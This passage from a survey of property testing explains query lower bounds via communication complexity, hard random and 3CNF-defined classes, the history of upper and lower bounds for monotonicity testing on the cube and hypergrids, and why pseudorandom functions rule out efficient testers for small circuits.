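Alice and Bob can answer each query by exchanging two bits. A tester with q queries therefore solves the problem with 2q bits, so q must be at least on the order of k. The argument covers adaptive testers because Alice and Bob both know each answer before the next query. Sağlam later raised this bound to k log k. The same pair of sets gives a bound of order k for k-juntas, and Blais and colleagues also apply the method to monotonicity for functions with many possible values.

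For k above n/2, Goldreich adds the sum of all n input bits to f. This turns a parity of k bits into a parity of n − k bits, preserves distances, and lets a tester compute each value of the new function from one value of f. Testing for a parity of k bits is therefore exactly as hard as testing for a parity of n − k bits, and the lower bound becomes the smaller of k and n − k, up to a constant factor. He treats such local reductions between testing problems as a third general method.

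The communication method works well only if Alice and Bob can compute each value of h with little communication. If the problem requires C bits of communication and computing each value of h takes at most B bits, the tester needs at least C/B queries. If h(x) depended on the values of f and g at many inputs, B would be large and the bound would be useless.

Another example, which Blais and colleagues credit to Goldreich, is the property of being a linear function of n variables modulo 3 whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Alice and Bob now hold arbitrary sets of numbers up to n, and they must exchange on the order of n bits to find out whether the sets overlap. Each adds up the variables in their own set, and h is the sum of the two results. It has a coefficient of 2 exactly when the sets overlap. Two different linear functions modulo 3 agree on at most a third of all inputs, so if the sets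 overlap, h is at distance at least 2/3 from the property. Alice and Bob can each send a value of 0, 1 or 2 in two bits, so each query takes four bits, and a tester needs on the order of n queries. Learning all the coefficients takes no more queries than that, up to a constant factor.

### Classes that force a tester to read a constant fraction of the table

A counting proof by Goldreich and colleagues shows that a class of functions chosen at random is almost certainly not testable. Let N = 2^n be the number of inputs, and let the class consist of 2^(N/10) functions chosen at random, which is a huge number but a tiny fraction of all 2^N functions. The proof needs two facts about the class, both of which hold with overwhelming probability when N is large.

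A random function is very likely to be far from every member of the class. It disagrees with any given function on about half the inputs, and the probability that it disagrees on less than a quarter is at most on the order of e^(−N/8). The class has about e^(0.07N) members, so the probability that at least one of them is this close is at most on the order of e^(−0.055N).

The second is that the class looks random on any N/20 inputs. There are 2^(N/20) possible patterns of values on these inputs, so each pattern should occur in about 2^(N/20) of the 2^(N/10) members. Because this number is so large, the actual count almost certainly lies between 1/2 and 3/2 of it. The probability of an exception is on the order of e^(−2^(N/20)/12), which is negligible even when summed over the at most 2^N combinations of inputs and pattern.

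If a class has both features, a deterministic algorithm making N/20 queries follows each path on a random member with between 1/2 and 3/2 times the probability it would have on a random function. Its probabilities of accepting a random member and a random function therefore differ by at most 1/4, so by Yao's principle no tester with N/20 queries works for ε = 1/4. For n = 30, a tester must read more than 53 million of the function's billion or so values. Random sampling, which works for any finite class, takes about 0.28N queries here, so the lower bound of N/20 is within a factor of six of the number needed.

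For other properties, the number of queries needed can fall anywhere between a constant and a constant fraction of the table. Bhattacharyya and colleagues derive from their analysis of the low-degree test that for every function q(n) there is an affine-invariant property testable with on the order of q(n) queries but not with fewer.

### Why passing two tests is not the same as passing both at once

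Let C be the hard class just described. Goldreich and colleagues use it to define two properties. A function has the first if it belongs to C or returns 0 on the all-zeros input, and it has the second if it belongs to C or returns 1 there. Changing at most one value gives any function either property, so for ε above 1/2^n a tester for either one can accept everything without making a query. But a function outside C cannot return both 0 and 1 on the same input, so the functions that have both properties are exactly the members of C, and testing for both requires querying a constant fraction of the table.

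If f passes both tests, it is probably close to some function with the first property and to some function with the second. These may be different functions, and every function with both properties may be far from f. Here, changing at most one value of a random function is enough to give it either one of the properties, but giving it both requires changing at least 1/4 of its values.

The union of two testable properties, by contrast, is testable. A function that is ε-far from the union is ε-far from each property, so a tester can run a test for each property, with error probability at most 1/6 each, and accept if either test accepts.

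Chen, Sudan and Xie (2010), in *Property Testing via Set-Theoretic Operations*, give a condition under which the intersection is also testable. Suppose that every function with only the first property is at distance at least ε₀ from every function with only the second. If f is within less than ε₀/2 of a function g with the first property and of a function h with the second, then g and h are less than ε₀ apart. At least one of them must then have both properties, so f is close to the intersection. It is therefore enough to run both tests with a distance parameter of at most ε₀/2. The condition fails in the example built from C, where a function with only the first property and a function with only the second may differ in a single value.

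A property that is hard to test can have a complement that is trivial to test. The complement is trivial when changing one value is enough to take any member out of the property, because every function is then in the complement or one value away from it. But Chen and colleagues construct a property that is hard to test and whose complement is also hard. It consists of functions close to polynomials of degree below n/2 over a large field, and its complement contains polynomials of degree exactly n/2. A tester that reads only n/2 values cannot distinguish these two kinds of polynomial.

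### Properties whose violations are all local

Ben-Sasson and colleagues found properties with simple definitions that are no easier to test than a random class, which has no short description. Each property is the set of N-bit strings that satisfy a fixed formula, which the tester knows. We can think of each string as the table of a function. The formula is in 3CNF, which means it is a list of clauses, each involving at most three bits, such as "bit 4 is 1, or bit 9 is 0, or bit 17 is 1". Its length is proportional to N, so an algorithm that reads the whole string can check it in linear time. If a string does not satisfy the formula, some clause fails, and three queries are enough to prove this. Yet for some of these formulas, every tester needs a number of queries proportional to N.

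The construction starts from linear equations, each requiring a fixed number of randomly chosen bits to add up to 0 modulo 2. Each bit appears in the same number of equations, and there are fewer equations than bits. With high probability no equation follows from the others, so for each equation there are strings that violate it and satisfy all the rest. The hard distribution picks one equation at random, then a random string that violates only that one.

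These strings are far from the property because, with high probability over the choice of equations, every string that violates exactly one of them contains at least εN ones. If such a string x differed in fewer than εN positions from a string y that satisfies all the equations, then x + y would violate exactly one equation and contain fewer than εN ones, which is impossible.

A tester that checks randomly chosen equations must check a constant fraction of them to have a good chance of finding the violated one. It could also add several equations together and check the sum, which fails if the violated equation is among them. Any bit that appears in an even number of the equations cancels, so if the sum of a large group involved only a few bits, a few queries would check the whole group. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that this almost certainly doesn't happen with random equations, because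 the sum of any sizeable fraction of them still involves a constant fraction of all N bits.

This argument covers only testers that fix their queries in advance and look for violated equations. But for a property closed under addition, any tester can be converted into one of this kind with the same number of queries, so other testers do no better. The new tester picks a random member v of the property, reads f at the inputs the old tester would query on v, and rejects only if these values violate an equation. Its error is one-sided, and it accepts a far string with probability at most the sum of the old tester's two error probabilities. Finally, Ben-Sasson and colleagues add new bits to the string, replace each long equation with equations on at most three bits, and write these as clauses.

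The fraction of the string that a tester provably has to read is below 10^−26, so the theorem describes how the number of queries grows with N but gives no useful bound for strings of practical length.

Linearity is also defined by constraints on three values, but it has many more of them. A table with N entries has about N²/6 triples x, y, x + y, and a function at distance 1/4 or more from linear violates over a third of these constraints. The 3CNF construction has about as many constraints as bits, and a string can be far from the property while violating only one equation. Local constraints are enough to make an affine-invariant property testable. The 3CNF result shows that they are not enough without symmetry, even when they are short and an algorithm can check all of them quickly.

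Having many free bits does not by itself make a set hard to test either. In the hard examples, a constant fraction of the N bits is free, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues left open whether a set this large, whose strings are all far apart, can have a tester with a constant number of queries. *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality* (2021) constructs sets that have such a tester, with any fraction of free bits below 1. *Good Locally Testable Codes* (2022) also gives an explicit construction.

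The hard 3CNF formulas are built from random graphs, and *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) notes that no explicit construction of those graphs is known. It avoids this problem by including an encoding of the formula in the tested string. One algorithm can then decide the property for every length n in time of order n log n, by decoding the formula and checking the assignment. Testing the property still takes on the order of n/log n queries.

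Some restricted formulas are easier. *Testing Properties of Constraint-Graphs* shows that the satisfying strings of a CNF formula are testable if each bit appears at most twice, and cites the 3CNF result as proof that three appearances can be too many. If every clause has at most two bits, on the order of √N queries are enough. Monotonicity is such a property because a function f is monotone if "f(x) = 0 or f(y) = 1" holds whenever y can be obtained from x by changing 0s to 1s. For functions on 100 bits, √N is about 10^15, but this bound applies to every list of two-bit clauses and does not use the regular structure of the monotonicity clauses.

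## How many queries does it take to test monotonicity?

A function is monotone if its value never falls when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Testers designed for this property need far fewer queries than the general tester for lists of two-bit clauses. *Testing monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2000) proved a query bound of order n/ε for the simplest of them, the edge tester.

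The 2^n inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two inputs that differ in one bit. An input y lies above x if changing some 0s in x to 1s gives y. In each round, the edge tester picks a random input, flips one random bit, and queries f at both ends of the resulting edge. It rejects if the edge is violated, meaning that f is 1 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end.

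A monotone function has no violated edges, so the tester always accepts it, which makes the error one-sided. Conversely, a function with no violated edges is monotone, because you can get from any input to any input above it by flipping one bit at a time. The tester's guarantee requires a stronger statement, that a function far from monotone has many violated edges.

### Sorting one bit at a time

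If f is ε-far from monotone, it violates at least a fraction ε/n of all edges. To prove this, we make f monotone and count the changes. For each bit position i in turn, the edges that flip bit i divide the inputs into pairs, and we swap the two values of every violated pair. This sorts f in direction i.

Sorting in direction i must not increase the number of violations in another direction j. If we fix all bits except i and j, we can write the values of the four remaining inputs in a table with rows j = 0 and j = 1 and columns i = 0 and i = 1. Sorting puts the 0s before the 1s in each row. A column is violated if it has a 1 in row j = 0 and a 0 in row j = 1. Suppose row j = 0 contains a ones and row j = 1 contains b ones. After sorting, a − b columns are violated, or none if a ≤ b. Before sorting, at least a − b columns were violated, because a violated column adds 1 to a − b and any other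 column adds at most 0. So the number of violations in direction j never goes up.

So each direction needs at most as many swaps as f originally had violated edges in that direction. If f had V violated edges, sorting all n directions makes it monotone and changes at most 2V values. A function that is ε-far from monotone needs at least ε·2^n changes, so V is at least ε·2^(n−1), out of the cube's n·2^(n−1) edges.

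A round therefore rejects with probability at least ε/n, and 1.1n/ε rounds are enough. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 11,000 rounds, or 22,000 queries.

### How far apart should the two inputs be?

The function f(x) = 1 − x_i, which negates a single input bit, shows that the edge tester cannot do much better. It violates every edge in direction i. These 2^(n−1) edges share no endpoints, and repairing each one takes at least one change, so f is at distance 1/2 from monotone. But they make up only 1/n of all edges, so the tester needs about n rounds to find one.

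Comparing inputs that differ in more bits is faster. Suppose the tester changes k random 0s of x to 1s. It finds a violation if bit i is among them, which happens with probability about k/n. For n = 10,000, flipping one bit finds a violation about once in 10,000 rounds, and flipping 100 bits finds one about once in 100 rounds.

For this function, even longer jumps are better, and comparing a random input with the all-ones input finds a violation half the time. Such long jumps stop working after a small change to the function. Almost all inputs have close to n/2 ones. For n = 10,000, about 95% have between 4,900 and 5,100. Let g equal 1 − x_i on the middle layers, the inputs whose number of ones is within √n of n/2. Let it return 0 on inputs with fewer ones and 1 on inputs with more. This g is still at distance more than 0.47 from monotone. But both inputs of a violating pair must lie in the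 middle layers, so they differ in at most 2√n bits, here 200, and a longer jump never finds a violation.

The same functions show that a non-adaptive tester with one-sided error needs on the order of √n queries. Such a tester can reject only if its queries include a violating pair, because otherwise some monotone function fits all the answers. Given any set of q queries, suppose we link two of them if both lie in the middle layers and one is above the other. Removing links that close a loop leaves at most q − 1 links and keeps linked inputs connected. If a violating pair differs in bit i, some link on the remaining path between the two inputs must flip bit i. Each link flips at most 2√n bits, so the queries can reveal a violation for at most 2√n·(q − 1) choices of i. The tester must reject each of the n functions with probability at least 2/3, so on average its queries must reveal a violation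 for at least 2n/3 of them. Hence q is more than √n/3. Fischer, Lehman and others proved a bound of this order in 2002.

### Violated edges and square roots

Jumps of length √n miss all the violations in some functions. Let f return 0 on inputs with fewer than n/2 ones, 1 on inputs with more than n/2 + 1 ones, and random bits on the two layers in between. Any violating pair consists of two neighbours, one in each of these layers. For n = 10,000, the edge tester finds such a pair about once in 500 rounds, and longer jumps never find one. This function is less than 1% away from monotone, but functions that are further away may also have violations that short jumps find and long ones miss.

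*On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015) gives a non-adaptive tester with one-sided error that makes √n/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The tester compares pairs of inputs at a range of distances up to about √n. The proof relies on an inequality about how the violated edges are spread over the cube.

In geometry, an isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the surface area of a shape with a given volume. On the cube, the shape is the set of inputs where f is 1, and its surface is the set of edges along which f changes. Let s(x) be the number of single-bit flips that change f(x), and let p be the fraction of inputs with value 1, so that f has variance p(1 − p). Michel Talagrand proved in 1993 that the average of √s(x) over all inputs is at least a constant times the variance. *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (Eldan,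 Kindler and colleagues, 2022) gives an elementary proof using Fourier coefficients.

The directed version counts only violated edges. Let v(x) be the number of violated edges at x if f(x) = 1, and 0 if f(x) = 0. Up to a factor logarithmic in n, Khot, Minzer and Safra's inequality is

average of √v(x) ≥ c · (distance from f to monotone),

where c is a positive constant. The distance to monotone appears where Talagrand's inequality has the variance. *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing* (2024) calls this a big mystery.

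The square root matters because functions about equally far from monotone can have their violated edges arranged in very different ways. For example, 1 − x_i and the reversed majority function, which returns 1 if at most half the bits are 1, are both at distance about 1/2 from monotone.

| | 1 − x_i | Reversed majority |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of inputs with v(x) > 0 | 1/2 | about 0.8/√n |
| Violated edges at each of them | 1 | n/2 |
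| Average of v(x) | 1/2 | about 0.4√n |
| Average of √v(x) | 1/2 | about 0.56 |

Only a tiny fraction of inputs to reversed majority have violated edges, and the average number of violated edges per input differs between the two functions by a factor of order √n. Only the average of the square root of the number of violated edges at each input is about the same for both.

### From the inequality to the tester

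To see where √n/ε² comes from, suppose for simplicity that a fraction σ of inputs have value 1 and d violated edges each, and that no other input with value 1 has any. The inequality then gives σ√d ≥ cε. Suppose the tester starts at one of these inputs and changes k random 0s to 1s. With probability of order kd/n, the changed bits include one of the d whose flip alone would change the value to 0. The start and end inputs then violate monotonicity if the other k − 1 flips do not change the value back to 1.

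How often they do depends on the number of edges along which f changes. By Parseval's equality, edges along which f rises can outnumber violated edges by at most (√n/2)·2^n. So if f changes along more than √n·2^n edges, at least (√n/4)·2^n of them are violated, and a jump of length 1 finds one with probability at least 1/(2√n). Otherwise, a random flip changes the value with probability at most 2/√n, and k flips do so with probability at most of order k/√n. This is well below σ if k is a small multiple of σ√n. A round with this k rejects with probability of order

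σ · kd/n ≈ σ²d/√n ≥ c²ε²/√n,

so on the order of √n/ε² rounds are enough. The tester does not know σ, which is why it tries jumps of several lengths.

A remaining difficulty is that the few inputs whose value is unstable under flips might be the upper ends of most of the violated edges. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved a stronger, robust inequality that holds however the violated edges are coloured red and blue. It counts red edges at the inputs with value 1 and blue edges at the inputs with value 0, and the average square root of the red count plus that of the blue count still satisfies the bound. As Eldan and colleagues explain, inequalities of this kind can be used to find a collection of edges that is spread evenly over the inputs at both ends, so that a few unstable inputs cannot affect most of it.

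Chakrabarty and Seshadhri had introduced directed inequalities into monotonicity testing in 2013 and used a weaker one to build a tester that makes about n^(7/8) queries. Chen, Servedio and Tan (2014) reduced this to about n^(5/6) in *New algorithms and lower bounds for monotonicity testing*. For n = 10^12, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε, the testers with bounds of n, n^(7/8), n^(5/6) and √n make 10^12, 3·10^10, 10^10 and one million queries, respectively.

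*Adaptive Boolean Monotonicity Testing in Total Influence Time* (2018) gives an adaptive tester whose query count grows with the function's total influence, the average of s(x). It needs fewer queries when f changes along few edges, but it does not lower the worst case below √n.

### Lower bounds since 2002

Showing that √n queries are necessary took much longer for testers with two-sided error. Chen, De, Servedio and Tan (2014) nearly proved this for non-adaptive testers in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ non-adaptive queries*. Their bound applies even when f is a threshold function, which returns 1 if a weighted sum of the input bits exceeds some value, with no single weight dominating. In *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity*, Belovs and Blais (2015) found an adaptive tester that needs only on the order of log n queries for such functions.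 Proving a bound for adaptive testers therefore required different hard functions.

Belovs and Blais proved lower bounds, and Chen, Waingarten and Xie improved on them in 2017. Chen, Chen and colleagues nearly closed the remaining gap in November 2025 with *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries*, and Minzer strengthened their result a month later in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, and c stands for any positive constant.

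| Date | Result by | Testers covered | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Fischer, Lehman and others | non-adaptive, one-sided error | √n |
| 2002 | Fischer, Lehman and others | non-adaptive | log n |
| 2014 | Chen, Servedio and Tan | non-adaptive | n^(1/5) |
| 2014 | Chen, De, Servedio and Tan | non-adaptive | n^(1/2−c) |
| 2017 | Chen, Waingarten and Xie | non-adaptive | √n |
| 2015 | Belovs and Blais | adaptive | n^(1/4) |
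| 2017 | Chen, Waingarten and Xie | adaptive | n^(1/3) |
| Nov 2025 | Chen, Chen and colleagues | any fixed number of adaptive rounds | √n |
| Nov 2025 | Chen, Chen and colleagues | adaptive | n^(1/2−c) |
| Dec 2025 | Minzer | adaptive, at one fixed distance ε | n^(1/2−o(1)) |

Here o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. Every row except the 2002 bound for one-sided error also covers testers with two-sided error.

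### Functions with secret variables

The adaptive bounds use Yao's principle with two distributions, one over monotone functions and one over functions that are far from monotone. Belovs and Blais built their distributions from random functions that Talagrand had studied. A slightly simplified version draws 2^√n terms, each the AND of √n randomly chosen input bits. An input with exactly n/2 ones satisfies a given term with probability 2^(−√n), so it satisfies one term on average and exactly one with probability about 37%. A term's region consists of the inputs in the middle layers that satisfy that term and no other.

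Each region has its own secret position s, chosen at random from the n input positions. In that region, f returns x_s in the monotone version and 1 − x_s in the other. In both versions, f returns 0 on inputs that satisfy no term and 1 on inputs that satisfy two or more. Outside the middle layers, f is constant in both versions, as for g above. The first version is monotone because changing 0s to 1s can only satisfy more terms.

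To tell the two versions apart, a tester has to query two inputs in the same region that differ at the secret position. Flipping more bits of an input x in the region makes it more likely that the secret position is among them. But changing many more than √n of the 1s to 0s almost certainly makes the term false, and changing many more than √n of the 0s to 1s moves the input out of the middle layers. Each query therefore seems to test only about √n positions, so covering all n would take about √n queries.

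Chen, Waingarten and Xie pointed out a faster strategy, now called the quadratic speedup. The tester first finds bits it can safely change to 0. It changes √n random 1s of x to 0s, and if the result is still in the region, none of these positions is in the term. For n = 10^12, a thousand such queries give about 10^9 safe positions. The tester can then change 10^9 of the 0s to 1s and return to the middle layers by changing the safe positions to 0s. Each query now tests about 10^9 new positions, so another thousand queries cover all 10^12. In general, q queries test about q²√n positions, which reaches n when q is about n^(1/4), so the bound of Belovs and Blais is the best possible for these functions.

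### How more levels block the speedup

Chen, Waingarten and Xie added a second level by placing 2^√n random clauses under each term, where each clause is the OR of √n input bits. An input belongs to a region if it satisfies exactly one term and fails exactly one of the clauses under it. Changing many 0s to 1s now almost certainly satisfies that clause, so changing many bits in either direction risks moving the input out of its region.

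The speedup still works, but less well. With n = 10^12, the tester spends 10^4 queries on a single term and finds 10^10 safe positions. It reuses this list in 100 regions under that term, spending 100 queries in each to try about 10^10 positions. That makes about 10^12 tries in total, and since every region has its own secret position, the tester probably hits one of them. This takes about n^(1/3) queries, which matches the lower bound. Adding a third or fourth level of the same kind does not make the function harder to test, because a tester can start from an input that has already passed the upper levels and attack only the last two.

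Chen, Chen and colleagues noticed that this attack tries mostly the same 10^10 positions in every region, so they gave all regions the same secret position s. In the functions that are far from monotone, each region independently returns x_s or 1 − x_s with equal probability. In the monotone functions, each region returns a constant, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The tester now has to try nearly n different positions, and repeating them in another region doesn't help.

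Until it does, the two versions look the same. If the queries in each region have tried out only a vanishing fraction of the positions in total, s is almost certainly not among them. All queried inputs in a region then agree at position s, so f is constant on them. That constant is 0 or 1 with equal probability, just as in the monotone version. The proof holds even if the tester also learns, for each queried input, which terms and clauses determined the value.

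With a shared secret, extra levels do help. Suppose p queries satisfy a given term and p′ of them fall in one region below it. The tester can have found at most about p√n safe positions for the term, and with the speedup it can try out at most about p′²√n positions within the region. So the region contributes at most min(p, p′²)·√n. The best strategy is to put √p queries in each of √p regions, which gives a total of p^(3/2)·√n. With another level on top, each part contributes at most min(p, p′^(3/2))·√n. The best strategy is then to put p^(2/3) queries in each of p^(1/3) parts, which gives p^(4/3)·√n.

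In the same way, q queries against L levels can check at most about q^(1+1/L)·√n different positions, which reaches n when q is about n^(L/(2L+2)). The exponent is 1/3 for two levels, 2/5 for four and 10/21 for twenty, and it passes 0.49 at fifty. Since it tends to 1/2, for any constant c > 0 no adaptive tester can succeed with n^(1/2−c) queries if ε is small enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues also sketch an attack that uses about n^(L/(2L+2)) queries against L levels, so the exponent cannot be improved for a given number of levels.

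### Testers with a few rounds of adaptivity

The speedup requires answers to earlier queries, because the tester must know which positions are safe before it can use them. This matters for testers that send their queries in a fixed number of batches, where each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues show that any such tester needs √n queries, up to logarithmic factors.

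The hard functions have as many levels as there are batches of queries. With slightly fewer than √n queries, each batch adds only a vanishing fraction of new positions at the next level down, so after the last batch the tester has tried almost none of the n positions. The paper's attack on the same functions needs one or two more batches. Sending queries in parallel, as a user might do to save time, therefore does not increase the exponent of the query count here, since the non-adaptive tester of Khot, Minzer and Safra already matches the bound.

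Adaptivity does help in testing a closely related property, unateness. A function is unate if it becomes monotone after negating some of its input bits. Chen, Chen and colleagues cite results showing that non-adaptive testers with one-sided error need on the order of n queries, up to logarithmic factors, while adaptive testers need about n^(2/3).

### What gap remains

The extra levels make the hard functions much closer to monotone. At each level, at most about 37% of inputs satisfy exactly one term or fail exactly one clause, and only the inputs that do so at every level reach a region. With fifty levels, this leaves at most about one input in 5·10^21. Changing f on these inputs alone makes it monotone, so the n^0.49 bound holds only for distances below that fraction. The theorem of Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore did not rule out a tester that makes n^0.49 queries at ε = 0.001.

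Minzer removed this limitation by turning a function f that is slightly far from monotone into a function f′ that is very far from it. The input to f′ consists of k separate inputs to f, divided into small groups, and f′ returns 1 if f returns 1 on every input in at least one group. If f is monotone, so is f′.

If f is ε-far from monotone, a fraction ε of its inputs have value 1 and can each be paired with a different input above them that has value 0. The group sizes are chosen so that, with probability about 35%, exactly one group consists entirely of inputs with value 1. If the groups are several times larger than 1/ε, that group probably contains one of the paired inputs. Replacing that input with its partner moves the input of f′ upwards but changes f′ from 1 to 0, which violates monotonicity. Such violations affect a constant fraction of the inputs of f′, however small ε is.

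Large groups rarely consist entirely of 1s, so f′ needs many such groups, and k grows exponentially with 1/ε. Each query to f′ takes k queries to f. Minzer keeps k small compared with n by adding levels very slowly as n grows. For any constant distance below about 0.35, every tester therefore needs at least n^(1/2−o(1)) queries.

This lower bound and the tester of Khot, Minzer and Safra differ by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Minzer expects that reducing this gap to a logarithmic factor would require hard functions whose distance from monotone shrinks only polynomially, rather than exponentially, as the exponent approaches 1/2. Chen, Chen and colleagues leave open whether their construction can be changed to achieve this.

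### Larger grids and other orders

An input may also consist of n whole numbers from 1 to m instead of n bits. A function on this grid is monotone if raising any of the numbers never lowers the function's value. For functions with values 0 and 1, Dodis and others showed in 1999 that the number of queries need not depend on m, with a tester that makes on the order of n/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors. *Directed Isoperimetric Theorems for Boolean Functions on the Hypergrid* (2022) extended the directed inequality to grids and obtained a tester with about m√n queries. *Improved Monotonicity Testers via Hypercube Embeddings* (2022) translated functions on grids into functions on the cube. *A $d^{1/2+o(1)}$ Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions on $d$-Dimensional Hypergrids* (2023), whose d is the n used here, then reduced the number of queries to n^(1/2+o(1)).

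The 2025 lower bounds for the cube also apply to these grids when m is even, so the exponent is 1/2 there as well. Given a function f on the cube, define a function on the grid by replacing each number in the input with 0 if it is at most m/2 and with 1 otherwise, then applying f. The new function is exactly as far from monotone as f, and a tester can compute each of its values with one query to f. Adaptivity can still reduce the number of queries slightly. *Domain Reduction for Monotonicity Testing* (2018) cites an earlier result that on grids with two coordinates an adaptive tester needs on the order of 1/ε queries, and non-adaptive testers need more by a factor of order log(1/ε).

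Functions with many possible values are harder to test. *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids* (2013) proves that for integer-valued functions, even an adaptive tester needs on the order of (n log m)/ε queries, and this many is also enough. Ignoring constants and treating ε as fixed, this is about 2,000 queries for n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, compared with about 10 for functions with values 0 and 1. On the cube, where m = 2, the bound is on the order of n/ε, so the edge tester is the best possible for integer values up to a constant factor.

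Fischer, Lehman and others had given a tester for real-valued functions on any partially ordered set of N points, where some pairs of points may not be comparable. It makes on the order of √(N/ε) queries, but the best lower bound had been far smaller. In *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs*, Yoshida (2026) proves that for some orders non-adaptive testers need nearly √(N/ε) queries. He hides violations in one of many sets of disjoint comparable pairs. The value at any single point has the same distribution whether or not the function is monotone, so a tester learns nothing until it queries both points of a pair from the chosen set. The construction needs many possible values. For functions with values 0 and 1 on general orders, the large gap between the old bounds remains.

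Yoshida also gives testers that do better when few pairs are comparable. On the cube with n = 100, they still need more than a billion queries, because they use only the number of edges and comparable pairs. The proof that 22,000 queries are enough for the edge tester uses the cube's directions to repair a function one bit at a time.

Even less is known when the output is a list of numbers. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) studies such functions because they describe rules for dividing goods among bidders. It notes that inequalities exist for vector-valued functions on the cube, but that nobody has yet derived a tester from them.

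## What can no efficient querier detect?

The lower bounds for parities, random classes and monotonicity are on the number of queries, and they hold even for a tester with unlimited computing power. An efficient querier, whose running time is polynomial in the input length n, is limited further, because it has only polynomially many steps in which to make queries and analyse the answers. If some well-studied problems in cryptography are as hard as they appear, there are functions with short descriptions that no efficient querier can tell from completely random functions.

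### A game with a keyed function

A function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings has a table of n·2^n bits, which is more than 10^40 for n = 128. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, asked whether a far smaller family could pass for the set of all these functions. A keyed family has one function F_K for each n-bit key K, and a single fast algorithm computes F_K(x) from K and x. A numbered list of 2^n randomly chosen functions would also have short keys, but no fast algorithm could compute the functions from their numbers.

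In their game, a fair coin decides whether the querier gets black-box access to F_K, for a random key K, or to a function drawn at random from all functions. The querier knows the algorithm behind the family but not the key. It may choose its queries adaptively, and then it guesses "keyed" or "random". Its advantage is the probability that it guesses "keyed" when given a keyed function, minus the probability that it guesses "keyed" when given a random one. A querier with advantage a is right with probability 1/2 + a/2. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient querier and every constant c, the advantage is below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

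"How to Construct Random Functions" opens with a remark by Alan Turing about a small program on a Manchester computer that answered each sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali show that their game is equivalent to a similar test. The querier reads F_K at inputs of its choice, then names a new input x. It receives F_K(x) and a random string, in random order, and has to say which is which. The family is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient querier does noticeably better than random guessing.

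One half of the proof turns a winner of the game into a predictor. Suppose a querier makes 1,000 different queries and has advantage 1/10. Consider 1,001 versions of the game, numbered from 0 to 1,000, where in version i the first i answers come from F_K and the rest are random strings. Version 0 is the game with a random function, and version 1,000 is the game with a keyed one. The querier's probability of guessing that the function is keyed rises by 1/10 over the 1,000 steps, an average of 1/10,000 per step. The predictor picks a step at random, names the query at that step as its x, and gives the querier one of the two strings the predictor receives. It is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/20,000. For any polynomial number of queries, this edge over 1/2 shrinks only polynomially, which the definition forbids.

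### One-way functions are enough

A function is one-way if it is fast to compute but, given its value at a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input with that value. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. Their 1983 paper had required one-way functions that never give two inputs the same value.

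Multiplication is a natural candidate for a one-way function, because nobody knows a fast way to recover two large primes from their product. As it stands, however, it doesn't meet the definition, because, as Goldwasser points out in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, an even product is trivial to invert by returning 2 and half the product. Being hard to invert on a noticeable fraction of inputs is still enough, because general methods turn any function with that property into a fully one-way function.

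Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. No weaker assumption would suffice for pseudorandom functions. The values of a pseudorandom function at a few fixed inputs, joined together, form a long string that looks random but comes from a short key. Goldwasser reports that a program that stretches short random strings in this way exists if and only if one-way functions do.

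A one-way function may be easy to tell from a random function. The RSA function raises x to a fixed power modulo the product of two primes, so its value at x·y is the product of its values at x and y. A querier can check this with three queries, as in the linearity test, and a random function almost never satisfies it. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali observe that all functions then believed to be one-way obey algebraic identities, which their construction hides from every efficient querier.

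### Why no efficient tester recognises small circuits

One property a function can have is being computable by a circuit with at most s gates, where each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of input bits or earlier results. Keeping only the first bit of F_K(x) gives functions with values 0 and 1. If we fix the key and write out the fast algorithm for F_K as individual gates, we get a circuit of polynomial size. So for some polynomial s, every function in the keyed family has the property.

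A random function is almost certainly far from every function that a small circuit computes, by the same kind of counting that showed random classes to be hard to test. Take n = 100 input bits and circuits of at most s = 1,000,000 gates. Each gate has three possible types and at most two inputs from about a million candidates, so there are fewer than 2^(42 million) circuits. A random function is within distance 1/4 of a given circuit's function with probability at most about 2^(−2·10^29). Multiplying by the number of circuits bounds the probability that it is this close to any of them, and the bound is still about 2^(−2·10^29).

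Suppose an efficient tester for this property works at ε = 1/4. It accepts every keyed function with probability at least 2/3, and it accepts a random function with probability at most 1/3 plus the negligible chance that the random function is not 1/4-far from the property. A querier that runs the tester and guesses "keyed" whenever it accepts therefore has an advantage of at least 1/3 minus a negligible amount, so no such tester exists if the family is pseudorandom.

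The argument also rules out much weaker testers. A tester that accepted functions with the property 51% of the time and far functions 49% of the time would still have an advantage of 2%. The failure also doesn't depend on a few unlucky keys, because an efficient algorithm produces any given output with almost the same probability on a random member of the keyed family as on a random function.

If a class has an efficient tester and random functions are far from it, the class cannot contain a pseudorandom family. The functions in a pseudorandom family therefore cannot all be linear, since a random function fails a round of the linearity test half the time. They cannot all be monotone either, because a random function violates monotonicity on a given edge of the cube with probability 1/4, and a monotone function never does.

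The result also explains why testers based on implicit learning can be slow even though they make few queries. Bshouty's tester for small circuits, for example, searches a huge set of candidates after making its queries. If pseudorandom functions exist, no method that is always fast can replace this search.

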